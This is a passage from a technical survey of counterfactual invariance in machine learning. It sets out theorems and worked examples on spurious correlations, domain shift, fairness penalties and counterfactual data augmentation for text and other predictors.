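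The penalties can establish one of these properties, distributional invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that if W is a valid adjustment set, distributional invariance given W is equivalent to independence from Z given W. The rating is a valid adjustment set in the confounded film data. If a predictor passes the conditional test there, changing the genre of films with the same rating would not change the distribution of its predictions, though predictions for individual reviews could still change.

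### The same data with every degree of invariance

Fawkes and Evans use a two-variable example to show how little we can infer about individual cases from independence. Z affects R, both are 0 or 1, and there is no hidden common cause, so the data are as informative as a randomised experiment. However complicated the process that produces R, each case must respond to Z in one of four ways.

| Response | R if Z = 0 | R if Z = 1 | Share of cases |
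|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | λ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | λ |
| Copies Z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − λ |
| Reverses Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − λ |

The shares in the last column are the only ones that make R equal to 1 half the time for each value of Z. Here λ can be any number from 0 to 0.5 and is unrelated to the penalty weight. The observed data are the same for every λ, and R is always independent of Z. But the share of cases in which R would stay the same if Z changed is 2λ, which ranges from 0 to 1. The two rules in the earlier example are the extremes. Copying X1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, where changing Z never changes R, and "X1 differs from X2" corresponds to λ = 0, where changing Z always changes R.

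Proposition 4.4 generalises the example by showing that no set of independences implies any bound on the probability that R(z) = R(z′), even if R is binary. The proof adds any number of other variables to the example and generates them all independently, so that every possible independence holds and λ is still free. Proposition 4.5 extends this to predictors. For a non-constant f, no set of independences implies that f is counterfactually invariant, and if f outputs 0 or 1, none implies a bound on how often its output flips. This is also why, as Silva argued, demographic parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness.

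Proposition 4.4 also states that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example, λ can be any point on a line segment, but only the endpoint 0.5 gives invariance, and a single point has zero length. The general proof uses the fact that invariance is a polynomial equation in the probabilities that define the model. Such an equation holds either everywhere or on a set of zero volume, and one model that satisfies the independences without being invariant rules out the first case.

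Something with measure zero can still happen. The measure here is volume in a space of possible probabilities, and real causal models aren't drawn at random from that space. The absence of any given causal effect also has measure zero, yet we are quite sure that a restaurant's cuisine has no effect on the weather. But the proposition does mean that confidence in invariance has to come from knowledge about the causal process, since the independence alone gives no reason to favour the one invariant model over the others.

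### When only a constant predictor is invariant

A predictor can be invariant to Z even when Z affects its input. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, Z and N are fair coins and X = 2Z + N. Changing Z moves X by 2, which never changes whether X is even, so a predictor that depends only on whether X is even is invariant.

This invariance is fragile. If Z moved X by 1 instead of 2 in one case out of a thousand, the predictor would no longer be exactly invariant. Proposition 4.6 shows that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the invariant functions are exactly those that use only variables Z doesn't affect. The proof is to find, for each function that uses an affected variable, one model in which changing Z changes the function's output, and then to apply the polynomial argument again.

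If Z affects every input, then for almost all such models only constant predictors are invariant. Fawkes and Evans point out that this matters for fairness, because many people have argued that a protected attribute affects nearly everything we record about a person. If so, the only counterfactually fair predictor would usually be one that treats everyone identically.

For text, the result depends on how we list the variables. If a single variable stands for the whole review, genre affects it, and the intended part X_Z^⊥ is almost always constant. If we list features separately and genre has no effect on some of them, any function of those features is invariant. The existence of a useful intended part is therefore an assumption about which effects are absent, and a penalty can't provide evidence for it. The predictor that counts "terrifying" as praise for horror films and "charming" as praise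 for romances is one of the fragile exceptions, because it is exactly invariant only if every reviewer who would write the first word about a horror film would write the second about a romance.

The theorem covers only discrete variables because a discrete model is a finite list of probabilities, which gives "almost all" a clear meaning. Text is discrete, so this restriction doesn't exclude it. But continuous models can behave differently. In the insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, the price based on both car and race is invariant, however strongly race affects the choice of car. This relies on an additive equation for the car variable, which is a special assumption among continuous models.

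Proposition 4.6 is also limited to exact invariance. A predictor whose prediction flips on one review in a million is not invariant, but few developers would mind. The proposition doesn't establish how far from invariant a good predictor has to be.

### A criterion that is sufficient

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) claim to give a condition under which a conditional independence does guarantee invariance. Under their distributional definition, a predictor is invariant in Z with respect to a set of recorded variables W if, among cases with W = w, its output would have the same distribution whichever value Z had been set to. Unlike Fawkes and Evans, they condition on the actual value of Z only if W includes Z.

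Their Theorem 3.2 takes the causal graph as given and makes two further assumptions:

- There is a valid adjustment set S for the joint effect of Z and W on the outcome.
- The variables in W other than Z have no direct causes outside Z and W except random noise, and the equation that produces them is injective in that noise, meaning that different noise values never lead to the same result.

If the predictor is then independent of Z and W together, given S, it is invariant in Z with respect to W.

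The proof follows the usual three steps for computing a counterfactual. Suppose X = 2Z + noise, and we observe Z = 1 and X = 5. The noise must have been 3, so if Z had been 0, X would have been 3. Injectivity ensures that there is always a single answer. The prediction under a different Z is therefore the prediction we would get by setting both Z and X to particular values. Because S is a valid adjustment set, we can work this out from ordinary data by looking at cases with those values and the same S. The assumed independence implies that the predictions have the same distribution for all such values, so changing Z makes no difference.

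Quinzan and colleagues enforce the independence with a penalty based on HSCIC, a kernel measure that is an alternative to DISCO and CIRCE. They measure success by how much a prediction varies when Z is set to different values, averaged over cases. Computing this requires the full causal model, so they could do it only for simulated data or for real data with an estimated model. On simulated data, the variation fell as the penalty fell.

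### Whether the two papers conflict

The two papers are consistent. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence doesn't establish almost-sure invariance, but they also show that it can establish distributional invariance when the adjustment set is W. They prove that the negative results apply again when W contains a variable that Z affects and R depends on. Quinzan and colleagues allow W to contain variables that Z affects, but they require the predictor to be independent of those variables given S.

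This requirement is much stronger than anything in the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, which requires only independence from Z. A trained predictor is a deterministic function of its inputs. If all those inputs are in Z, W or S, and the output is independent of Z and W given S, then the output can't vary once S is fixed, so the predictor must be a function of S alone. In Quinzan and colleagues' examples, Z doesn't affect S, so the predictor is invariant because it ignores everything that Z affects. These are the same predictors that Proposition 4.6 allows, but here the conclusion doesn't need injectivity.

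One experiment uses drawn shapes, with horizontal position as the spurious factor. The criterion requires predictions to be independent of horizontal position, scale, colour and orientation, given shape and vertical position. A network that satisfies it exactly can use only shape and vertical position, even if scale and orientation would improve its predictions.

Quinzan and colleagues report that driving the penalty to zero usually makes predictions too poor to be useful, and they recommend choosing the largest penalty weight that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set tolerance. On a census dataset, they predicted income with gender and age as the protected attributes. At near-perfect invariance, their method was about as accurate as a predictor that used only variables these attributes don't affect. On one simulated dataset, it did better than such a predictor, though its predictions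 still varied a little. The practical benefit therefore seems to come from predictors whose penalty is not zero, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

Injectivity alone does not determine whether R changes when Z changes. In the two-variable example, the equation is injective if every case gives either always 0 or always 1, regardless of Z. It is also injective if every case either copies Z or reverses it. Changing Z never changes R in the first model and always changes it in the second, yet the observed data are identical.

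If W is empty and no adjustment is needed, the criterion requires only independence from Z, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the overall distribution of predictions. The rule "X1 differs from X2" therefore satisfies it. Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and untestable, but argue that any method for guaranteeing invariance from observational data needs assumptions at least comparably strong.

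### What the drop in label flips shows

Despite these results, the matched penalty worked in experiments by Veitch and colleagues. In their test with artificial suffixes, the conditional penalty reduced flips in the predicted label to as little as 1.4% of reviews.

Part of the explanation may be that the models also had to be accurate. Suppose the label and Z each have two values, and Z doesn't affect the label. If a predictor gives different answers for the two versions of a review, one must be wrong. In an anticausal problem that fits the assumed graph, a predictor that passes the conditional test has the same error rate for each label whichever value Z is set to. The share of reviews whose prediction changes with Z can therefore be at most twice the error rate. For example, a predictor with a 5% error rate changes its answer on at most 10% of reviews.

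Neither accuracy nor independence is enough by itself. In the anticausal example, copying X2 is right 90% of the time, but its prediction flips in every review because it fails the conditional test. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence without accuracy gives no bound. The argument also doesn't carry over to the causal direction with confounding. There, the rule in the gadget example passes the marginal test and is right 75% of the time, but its prediction still always flips. The marginal test doesn't constrain how the predictor's errors would change if someone intervened on Z.

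The bound can't explain a figure as low as 1.4%, because that would require an error rate of 0.7%, far lower than anyone would expect from a model that predicts star ratings from the first twenty tokens of a review. A more likely explanation is that a network learns to ignore the suffix more easily than it learns to use it in ways that happen to cancel. For the effects to cancel exactly, BERT would have to use different evidence depending on the suffix and be equally reliable in both cases. This is a conjecture about how networks learn, and none of the theorems supports it.

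The suffix experiment measures invariance directly because its counterfactuals are exact. It shows that the models tested were close to invariant. A low penalty on another dataset would not show that a model is close to invariant.

The experiments on natural reviews provide weaker evidence, because swapping adjectives only approximates a counterfactual. A model could pass this test and still rely on sentiment expressed elsewhere in the review.

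## What does an invariant predictor guarantee when the data distribution changes?

A counterfactually invariant predictor ignores the spurious factor Z, so it should keep working when the association between Z and the label changes. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best one in the new setting, so a developer can find it without data from that setting. But the theorem covers only some kinds of change, and a predictor that is not invariant sometimes performs better.

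### Which changes the theorem covers

Two distributions P and Q are causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, P(Y) = Q(Y), and differ only in the distribution of the hidden common cause U, in the selection rule S, or in both. For example, book reviews might be rare in the training data but common once the model is in use, which changes the distribution of U. Or the training data might include only films with at least 100 reviews, while the model is used on every film, which changes S. The way an opinion turns into text must stay the same, so if reviewers start using new slang, the old and new data are not causally compatible.

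Theorem 4.2 concerns the invariant risk minimiser under squared error or cross-entropy loss. If the training distribution P and the target distribution Q are causally compatible, the same predictor is the invariant risk minimiser for both, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- the problem is anticausal;
- the problem is causal-direction with no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
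- the problem is causal-direction with no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of the intended part and the hidden cause on the label simply add up.

### Why the best invariant predictor stays the best

Every invariant predictor is a function of the intended part X_Z^⊥. For both losses, the best such function is the average label given that part, E[Y | X_Z^⊥], which for a 0-or-1 label is the probability that Y = 1. So we need to show that this average is the same under P and Q.

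In the anticausal case, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X_Z^⊥) = P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) · P(Y) / Σ_y P(X_Z^⊥ | Y = y) · P(Y = y).

P(Y) is the same under both distributions by definition. P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) is also the same, because conditioning on Y blocks every path from the intended part to U and S. The left-hand side is therefore unchanged, since nothing on the right-hand side changes. The same argument works for selection in the causal direction, where Y is the middle of the chain X_Z^⊥ → Y → S.

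With confounding in the causal direction, Y is a collider between the intended part and U, so P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) does depend on the distribution of U. Veitch and colleagues therefore assume that

Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ,

where ξ is noise that averages zero for every value of the intended part. Since U is independent of the intended part,

E[Y | X_Z^⊥] = g(X_Z^⊥) + E[g̃(U)].

Only the last term could change, and it stays fixed because it equals E[Y] − E[g(X_Z^⊥)]. E[Y] is fixed because P(Y) is, and E[g(X_Z^⊥)] is fixed because U doesn't affect the intended part.

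A variant of the gadget example shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose technical detail raises the share of gadget reviews that shoppers find helpful from 10% to 90%, but lowers it for book reviews from 60% to 40%. Half of the reviews of each product contain detail, so half of all reviews are helpful whatever the mix of products. If 10% of the training reviews are of books, 85% of the reviews with detail are helpful and 15% of those without. The best invariant rule predicts "helpful" when there is detail and is right 85% of the time. If 90% of the reviews in the new setting are of books, 45% of the reviews with detail are helpful and 55% of those without. The same rule is then right only 45% of the time, and the best invariant rule is to predict "helpful" when there is no detail.

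Requiring P(Y) to stay fixed is also more restrictive in this case than it looks. In the earlier confounded example, where P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4·X1 + 0.4·U and U is 0 or 1, any change in how often U = 1 changes P(Y), so the theorem covers no change in the distribution of U. If a hidden cause has more than two possible values, its distribution can change in some ways without changing P(Y). For example, very generous and very strict voters could both become more common while average generosity stays the same.

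### The anticausal example after a shift

In the anticausal example, X1 matches the label Y 75% of the time, and X2, the copy of Z, matches it 90% of the time. Suppose we deploy the model at a site whose selection rule favours the opposite combinations, so that Z equals Y 10% of the time, while half the labels are still 1.

A predictor trained only for accuracy copies X2, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% when the site changes. The invariant predictor copies X1 and is right 75% of the time at both sites. If the predictors output probabilities, the cross-entropy of the one trained only for accuracy rises from 0.28 to 1.70, far worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%. The invariant predictor's cross-entropy stays at 0.56.

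In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) ran almost this experiment with small neural networks. They trained on two environments in which Z agreed with the label 95% and 70% of the time, and tested on one in which it agreed 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 10.0% accuracy, while IRM and their own method reached 74.9% and 74.8%.

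At the original site, the invariant rule is 15 points less accurate than copying X2. Copying X2 is right as often as Z agrees with Y, so the invariant rule is more accurate at the new site only if agreement there is below 75%. If agreement there can only be 90% or 10%, a developer who is more than about 81% sure it is 90% gets higher expected accuracy from copying X2. Veitch and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their review experiments.

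### When independence is enough

Theorem 4.2 is about predictors that are exactly invariant, and a developer who trains with a penalty can't be sure of having one. In the anticausal case, though, a predictor needs only the conditional independence for its risk to stay constant. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* proves this. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the average loss among cases with a given label is the same for every value of Z. Call it R_y. The overall risk is then

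Σ_y P(Y = y) · R_y,

which doesn't depend on how Y and Z are associated.

For example, the earlier predictor that used the opinion of the acting for horror films and of the plot for romances fails stress tests, but it is right 75% of the time under every causally compatible distribution. It is therefore acceptable to a developer who cares only about accuracy after such a shift, but not to one who needs the prediction for each review to stay the same.

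Marginal independence does not provide this protection. In the variant of the gadget example, the rule based on technical detail is independent of sentiment before and after the shift, but its accuracy falls from 85% to 45%.

### Is the invariant predictor the safest choice?

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other. A developer who knows only that the target will be causally compatible with the training data may want the minimax predictor, the one whose highest risk over all such targets is as low as possible. By Theorem 4.4, the invariant risk minimiser is not minimax in general, but it is if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and P(Z, Y) satisfies overlap. Overlap means that any value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

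The proof starts with a predictor that beats the invariant one by using a proxy for Z. For the combinations of Z and Y where this predictor does better, a new selection rule picks cases with the same Z but a different label, and on those cases the predictor does worse. Overlap guarantees that such cases exist. Without it, every horror film in the population might have a bad rating. No selection rule could then produce a favourable horror review, and a model could safely treat "horror" as a bad sign. Since the proof works by changing the selection rule, I think it is less convincing for the confounded causal-direction case, where Theorem 4.2 excludes selection.

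A result from Makar and colleagues allows a shorter argument in the anticausal case. They prove that when the label and the spurious factor are independent, the best predictor overall uses only the intended features. If the label is two-valued, overlap ensures that some selection rule produces such data. No predictor has lower risk than the invariant one there, and the invariant one has the same risk everywhere, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. In the binary example, this is the site where Z agrees with Y half the time, and copying X1 is the most accurate rule.

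The purely spurious condition matters because of X_{Y∧Z}, the part of the input tied to both the label and Z. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the whole input is

X = AND(Y, Z),

so that X is 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. Suppose reviewers write "hilarious" if and only if a film is good (Y = 1) and a comedy (Z = 1), and the model sees nothing else. Had a good comedy been a horror film, the word would have been missing. An invariant predictor must therefore give the same answer with or without the word, so it is a constant. But "hilarious" always means that the film is good, whatever the mix of films.

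If Y and Z are each 1 half the time and agree in 90% of cases, predicting "good" exactly when the word appears is right 95% of the time. If they agree in only 10% of cases, it is still right 55% of the time. A constant prediction is right 50% of the time in both situations. The contrast is even starker in Veitch and colleagues' causal-direction example, where Z determines the text and the text determines the label. The text predicts the label perfectly under every distribution, but the only invariant predictors are constants. A developer who wants only robustness has no reason to discard such information. Discarding it needs another justification, such as a judgement that the label ought not to depend on Z in this way.

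### When the label frequencies change too

The Bayes' rule argument fails if P(Y) changes, even in the anticausal case. If the share of favourable ratings in the binary example falls from 50% to 10%, the chance that a review with X1 = 1 is favourable falls from 75% to 25%. The best invariant rule is then to always predict "unfavourable", which is right 90% of the time, while copying X1 is still right 75% of the time.

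Copying X1 stays equally accurate only because the rule is equally reliable for both labels. If it were right for 90% of favourable reviews and 60% of unfavourable ones, the same change would reduce its accuracy from 75% to 63%.

P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) stays the same, so the predictions are easy to correct if we know the new label frequencies. In training, the odds that a review with X1 = 1 was favourable were 3 to 1. The new frequencies multiply these odds by 0.1/0.9, which gives 1 to 3, or the correct 25%. With additive confounding in the causal direction, the correction is to add the change in the average label to every prediction.

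Jiang and Veitch argue that invariance should still help without any correction, because it removes the unstable part of the input. No theorem establishes this, but they tested it on VLCS, which contains photographs from four sources with different proportions of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The results modestly support the argument. Their method did better than ordinary training on two of the sources, by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points, and about equally well on the other two.

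### How later guarantees differ

Later papers change what the developer has to know and what the theory promises in return.

| Work | What may change | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | The hidden cause's distribution or the selection rule | Known causal graph and fixed P(Y), with additive effects in the confounded causal-direction case | The best invariant predictor stays the best invariant predictor |
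| Jiang and Veitch | The hidden cause's distribution | Anticausal data from several environments, but no record of Z | Nothing formal for the trained model |
| *DeconDTN-Toolkit* | P(Y given Z) | Recorded Z and fixed P(Y) | An invariant predictor has constant risk |
| *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* | Averages of squares and products of the variables, within a limit | Two environments and a linear predictor | The lowest worst-case squared error within the limit |

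Jiang and Veitch drop the requirement that someone has identified and recorded Z. In exchange, they need several training environments, and they assume that the intended part of the input doesn't influence the part affected by Z. In a photograph, this means that one could change the object without changing the background. Their method, ACTIR, learns an invariant predictor g and a set of unstable features h, and combines them in each environment e as

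f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X),

where only the weights M_e differ between environments. If g and h separate the input correctly, then g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y, and a penalty pushes the model towards this independence. The penalty enforces only a weaker condition, that g be uncorrelated with the part of h that Y doesn't predict. Jiang and Veitch say plainly that even the full independence would not guarantee the right separation.

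The unstable features are useful once a few labelled examples from the new setting are available. In the experiment that resembles the binary example, Z agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data, so the opposite of Z is right 90% of the time. With ten labelled examples, ACTIR's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 89.3%, while IRM's stayed at about 74%. On the ACTIR paper's version of Colored MNIST, ACTIR reached 70.3% without using a record of the colours, compared with 60.0% for IRM and 28.2% for ordinary training. ACTIR's settings were chosen on data where colour agreed with the label 20% of the time, close to the 10% in the test data.

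The method also needs training environments that differ in the right ways. When Jiang and Veitch used it to train a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the model scored 62.1% on sketches, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. They suspect the training environments were too similar, since all three contain colour and the sketches do not.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* studies provenance shift, in which Z is the source of a document and the frequency of the label within each source changes. For example, one clinic might deliberately collect notes that mention substance abuse for the training data, then send its ordinary notes once the model is in use. The paper proves that a counterfactually invariant predictor has the same risk before and after such a change if P(Y) stays fixed. In the causal direction, the proof also requires that the association is purely spurious and that changing the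 source would never change the label. The requirement about changing the source conflicts with the paper's own causal graph, in which the source causes the label. The result makes most sense if the association comes from how people gathered the documents, as in the clinic example. It does not cover hidden common causes.

Its experiments also show how much a trained model can differ from the predictor in the theorem. In the training data, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The test data reversed this imbalance. Average worst-group accuracy across three datasets of clinical notes and online posts was as follows.

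| Training method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, marginal | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, conditional | 0.56 |
| Standard MMD | 0.58 |
| IRM | 0.59 |
| Repeating examples to balance the data | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples to balance the data | 0.65 |

According to the theory, conditional independence is the right condition here, but the conditional adversarial method did no better than ordinary training. Simply balancing the data did best. This may be because balancing makes the label independent of the source, and Makar and colleagues showed that the best predictor then uses only the intended features. Balancing is practical when the source has two values, but according to the paper, it becomes much harder when Z has many rare values.

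*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) needs neither a causal graph nor a fixed P(Y). It fits a linear predictor with coefficients β by minimising

½ · R_+(β) + (γ/2) · R_Δ^+(β).

R_+ is the sum of the squared-error risks in two training environments, and R_Δ^+ measures how far β is from the coefficients that best account for the difference between the environments. With one input, suppose the average of X² is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and the average of XY is 0.9 in the first and 1.4 in the second. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives a slope of 2.3/3, or 0.77. But from the first environment to the second, the average of X² rises by 1 and the average of XY rises by only 0.5, which suggests a slope of 0.5. The method's slope is (2.3 + 0.5γ)/(3 + γ), which falls from 0.77 when γ = 0 to 0.57 when γ = 9, and approaches 0.5 as γ grows.

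The minimised formula equals the worst-case risk over all possible environments whose averages of squares and products stay within a limit set by the training data. A larger γ extends this limit in the directions in which the two training environments differ. By choosing γ, the developer decides how much accuracy on familiar data to give up for protection against larger changes, whereas exact invariance does not allow this choice.

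This protection has no causal meaning without further assumptions. In one simulation, the true causal coefficients were 1 and 0, but an intervention acted directly on the label, so the method's estimates converged to 0.44 and −0.92 and relied heavily on a variable that was an effect of the label. Recovering the causal coefficients requires two averages to stay the same across environments: the average label given its causes, and the average product of each input with the remaining error. The two environments must also differ enough in every direction.

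A method with a lower worst-case risk than another can still have a higher risk in most environments. The paper tested the robust method on gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene from nine others under 417 interventions that were not in the training data. When trained on all 12,605 cells, ordinary least squares had the lower error for about 75% of these interventions, mostly by small margins, while the robust method had larger gains in a minority. With only 100 cells from each training environment, ordinary least squares had the lower error for 23% of the interventions.

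## When is counterfactual training data enough to identify the intended predictor?

A developer who has both a review and its counterfactual version can enforce counterfactual invariance directly by requiring the same prediction for each. If such pairs are exact and cover every kind of input, they determine which predictors are invariant, and the developer doesn't have to choose between the marginal and the conditional penalty. Real pairs rarely meet either condition, though, and causal direction matters again when someone has to label the edited versions.

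### Two kinds of counterfactual example

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an input that differ only because the spurious factor Z changed. For example, the same diner might review a Mexican meal in one version and an equally pleasing Indian meal in the other. The prediction should be the same for both.

Other edits change the content that the label depends on, so the prediction should change too. Someone might rewrite "the fish was superb" as "the fish was stale", leave the cuisine unchanged, and label the result negative. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) presents a method for generating such edits for sentiment classification. It allows larger rewrites than word-by-word editing because they make the new text more likely to have the intended label.

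A model can learn from pairs which differences to ignore and from label-changing edits which differences matter, but neither is enough alone to identify the intended predictor. A predictor that outputs "three stars" for every review treats both halves of every pair alike. A predictor with a slight bias towards "positive" for Indian restaurants can still classify both versions of the fish review correctly. Label-changing edits do weaken this shortcut indirectly. If a dataset includes an edited version of every review, each cuisine appears equally often with either label, so cuisine alone no longer predicts the label.

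### Adding examples or penalising differences

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways to use counterfactual pairs. The developer can add the second version to the training data with the label of the first, or can penalise the difference between the two predictions. Under squared loss, the two are closely related. If f₁ and f₂ are the predictions for the two versions and f̄ is their average, then

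½(Y − f₁)² + ½(Y − f₂)² = (Y − f̄)² + ¼(f₁ − f₂)².

The left-hand side is the average loss when both versions have the label Y, so adding the second version already penalises the difference, with a weight fixed at ¼. A separate penalty lets the developer choose the weight and needs no label for the second version.

A weight of ¼ can be too small. Suppose half of all films are good, and the reviewers write "hilarious" if and only if a film is both good and a comedy. We pair each review with its version for the other genre and copy the rating, which is correct because changing the genre doesn't change the film's quality. Every good film then contributes one text with the word and one without, and every bad film contributes two without. All the texts with the word are about good films, as are a third of the texts without it. A model trained on the enlarged dataset will therefore predict 1 for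 texts with the word and ⅓ for texts without it, so its prediction for a good film still depends on genre. A strong enough penalty on differences between paired predictions pushes both values to ½.

Adding the missing versions has the same effect as assigning genre by coin flip. It removes the correlation between genre and rating, but the model can still use words that genre affects.

*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) extends the penalty from pairs to groups of any size. The extended penalty is the variance of the predictions within each group of observations that share a label and an identity, whereas ordinary training ignores this grouping. For a group of two, that variance is the term ¼(f₁ − f₂)².

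### What exact pairs settle

Suppose we have exact pairs for every kind of input and every value of Z. Each pair links two inputs that must receive the same prediction. Following these links sorts the inputs into groups, and the invariant predictors are those that are constant within each group. The groups correspond to the values of X_Z^⊥, so the best invariant predictor under squared loss is again E[Y | X_Z^⊥], the average label in each group.

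In the earlier binary examples, X1 is the intended feature and X2 is a copy of Z. Every pair links two inputs with the same X1, so there are two groups. The groups' average labels are 0.75 and 0.25 in the anticausal data, and 0.70 and 0.30 in the causal-direction data with confounding. The same procedure finds the right predictor in both cases, although the two datasets need different penalties.

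Pairs can also distinguish between the two causal stories that fitted the table of 4,000 reviews. In the anticausal story, changing Z can change feature B but never A, while in the causal-direction story it can change A but never B. A single exact pair in which A changes therefore rules out the anticausal story. Pairs would also exclude the rule "output 1 if X1 differs from X2", which passes the marginal test even though its output flips with Z. Either standard penalty would partly discard intended features that share a cause with Z, but matching preserves them because intended features never differ within a pair.

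For the pairs to identify the predictor that the developer wants, six assumptions have to hold:

1. Each edit changes Z and everything that Z affects, and nothing else.
2. Z includes every factor that the predictor should ignore.
3. The pairs cover every direction in which those factors can move the input.
4. The intended features vary enough in the training data to show how each of them relates to the label.
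5. The labels of edited inputs are correct, if training uses them.
6. Confounding does not distort the relation between the intended features and the label.

### One intended and two spurious coordinates

A linear model shows what happens when the pairs miss a spurious factor. Let the input have an intended coordinate A and two spurious coordinates B and C, and let the prediction be

w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C.

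If the two examples in a pair differ only in B, by an amount b, equal predictions require w_B·b = 0, so the weight on B must be zero, while the weight on C can be anything. If B and C both rise by 1, equal predictions require only that w_B = −w_C. Forcing both weights to zero takes two pairs in which B and C change in different proportions.

Suppose that

Y = A + N, B = N + E₁ and C = N + E₂,

where A, N, E₁ and E₂ are independent, with average zero and variance 1. N is a hidden cause that links the label to both spurious coordinates. The table gives the mean squared error of the best linear predictor under each set of constraints. "Reverses" means that N enters the coordinate with a minus sign in the new data.

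| Pairs used in training | w_B and w_C | Error on data like the training set | Error if B and C both reverse | Error if only C reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ and ⅓ | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| Pairs that vary B | 0 and ½ | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Pairs that vary B and pairs that vary C | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the pairs vary only B, the model makes up for the lost information by relying more on C. If the relation between C and the label then reverses, the error is about twice what it would have been with no pairs. Such incomplete coverage may be common in text, since *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that Joshi and He (2022) traced the weak results of training on edited text to a lack of diversity in the edits.

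Edits that change too little have the same effect. If an edit replaces the word "Mexican" but leaves the tacos in the review, the model learns to ignore that word but can still infer the cuisine from the food.

Edits that change too much cause a different problem. Suppose two edits each raise B by 1, but one accidentally raises A by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1. Equal predictions within both pairs require

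0.1·w_A + w_B = 0 and −0.1·w_A + w_B = 0,

which forces w_A to zero as well. Two small mistakes are enough to make the model discard the intended feature.

### Noisy Counterfactual Matching

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, propose a method for pairs with errors of this kind, called Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM). It works in four steps:

1. Subtract one half of each pair from the other, and make the differences the columns of a matrix.
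2. Find the direction along which the differences are largest, then the largest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which also gives each direction a size, its singular value.
3. Keep the first r directions and remove them from every training input.
4. Train an ordinary linear model on what is left.

For the two faulty edits above, the first direction is exactly B's, with a singular value of 1.41, and the second is A's, with a singular value of 0.14. NCM removes B and keeps A when r = 1, but removes both when r = 2, as exact matching would.

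Bai and colleagues justify the method using an ideal predictor, the one with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of environments. Their Proposition 1 states that this predictor makes the same prediction for both halves of a counterfactual pair if the environments differ only in variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. If the predictor responded to such a variable, the variable's most damaging value could be common in some environment, so ignoring the variable gives a lower worst-case loss.

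The lemma behind this proposition is the stronger claim that the ideal predictor ignores every variable that does not cause the label. This suits problems in the causal direction, but in the film example the rating causes the whole text, so the lemma as worded would exclude even the part the predictor is meant to use. The algorithm doesn't do this, because it removes only directions in which the pairs differ. Pairs that change only genre are therefore as useful for film reviews as pairs that change sentiment are for the helpfulness votes.

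Theorem 1 bounds the error in a new environment. For logistic regression with weights θ,

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ · (misalignment),

where the misalignment measures how much of the shift in the new environment lies outside the directions that NCM removed. For squared error, the bound is twice the training error plus 2‖θ‖² times the squared misalignment. Corollary 3 then relates the misalignment to the pairs:

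misalignment ≤ 2√λ₁ · ‖ε‖ / (σ_s − σ_{s+1}) + √λ_{s+1}.

Here λ₁ is the average squared size of the shift along its largest direction, λ₂ along the next largest, and so on. The σ's are the singular values that the pair differences would have if the pairs were exact, and ‖ε‖ is the largest singular value of the errors in the pairs. The index s is the smaller of r and the number of spurious dimensions.

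The first term depends on the quality of the pairs relative to their diversity. If r is at least the number of spurious dimensions, σ_{s+1} is zero and the denominator is the spread of the pairs along the direction they cover least. Halving the errors, or doubling that spread, halves the term. The second term is the part of the shift along spurious directions that NCM does not remove because r is too small. If r is too large, both terms can be small, but NCM also deletes useful directions and the training loss rises. The number of spurious dimensions in real data is unknown, so choosing r is partly guesswork.

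The corollary requires the pair differences, without their errors, to span the whole spurious space, and ‖ε‖ to be at most about 29% of the gap σ_s − σ_{s+1}. If B were the only spurious coordinate, the two faulty edits would qualify, with ‖ε‖ at 10% of the gap. The proof also assumes that the pair differences and the shift have the same main directions. The two sets of directions span the same space when r covers every spurious dimension, but with a smaller r, the pairs might vary mostly along B while the new environment shifts mostly along C.

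These bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting actual errors. In the linear example with no pairs, the squared-error bound when both coordinates reverse is 20.2, while the true error is 3.00.

When exact pairs span the spurious space, the test error equals the training error. This takes only as many pairs as there are spurious dimensions, provided that no pair's difference is a combination of the others. Both errors can still be high, as in the last row of the table, where the error is 1.00 everywhere. In simulated data with 20 spurious dimensions, Bai and colleagues found that 20 exact pairs gave the same accuracy as training on the new environment itself. Pairs with small errors did equally well, but larger errors reduced accuracy.

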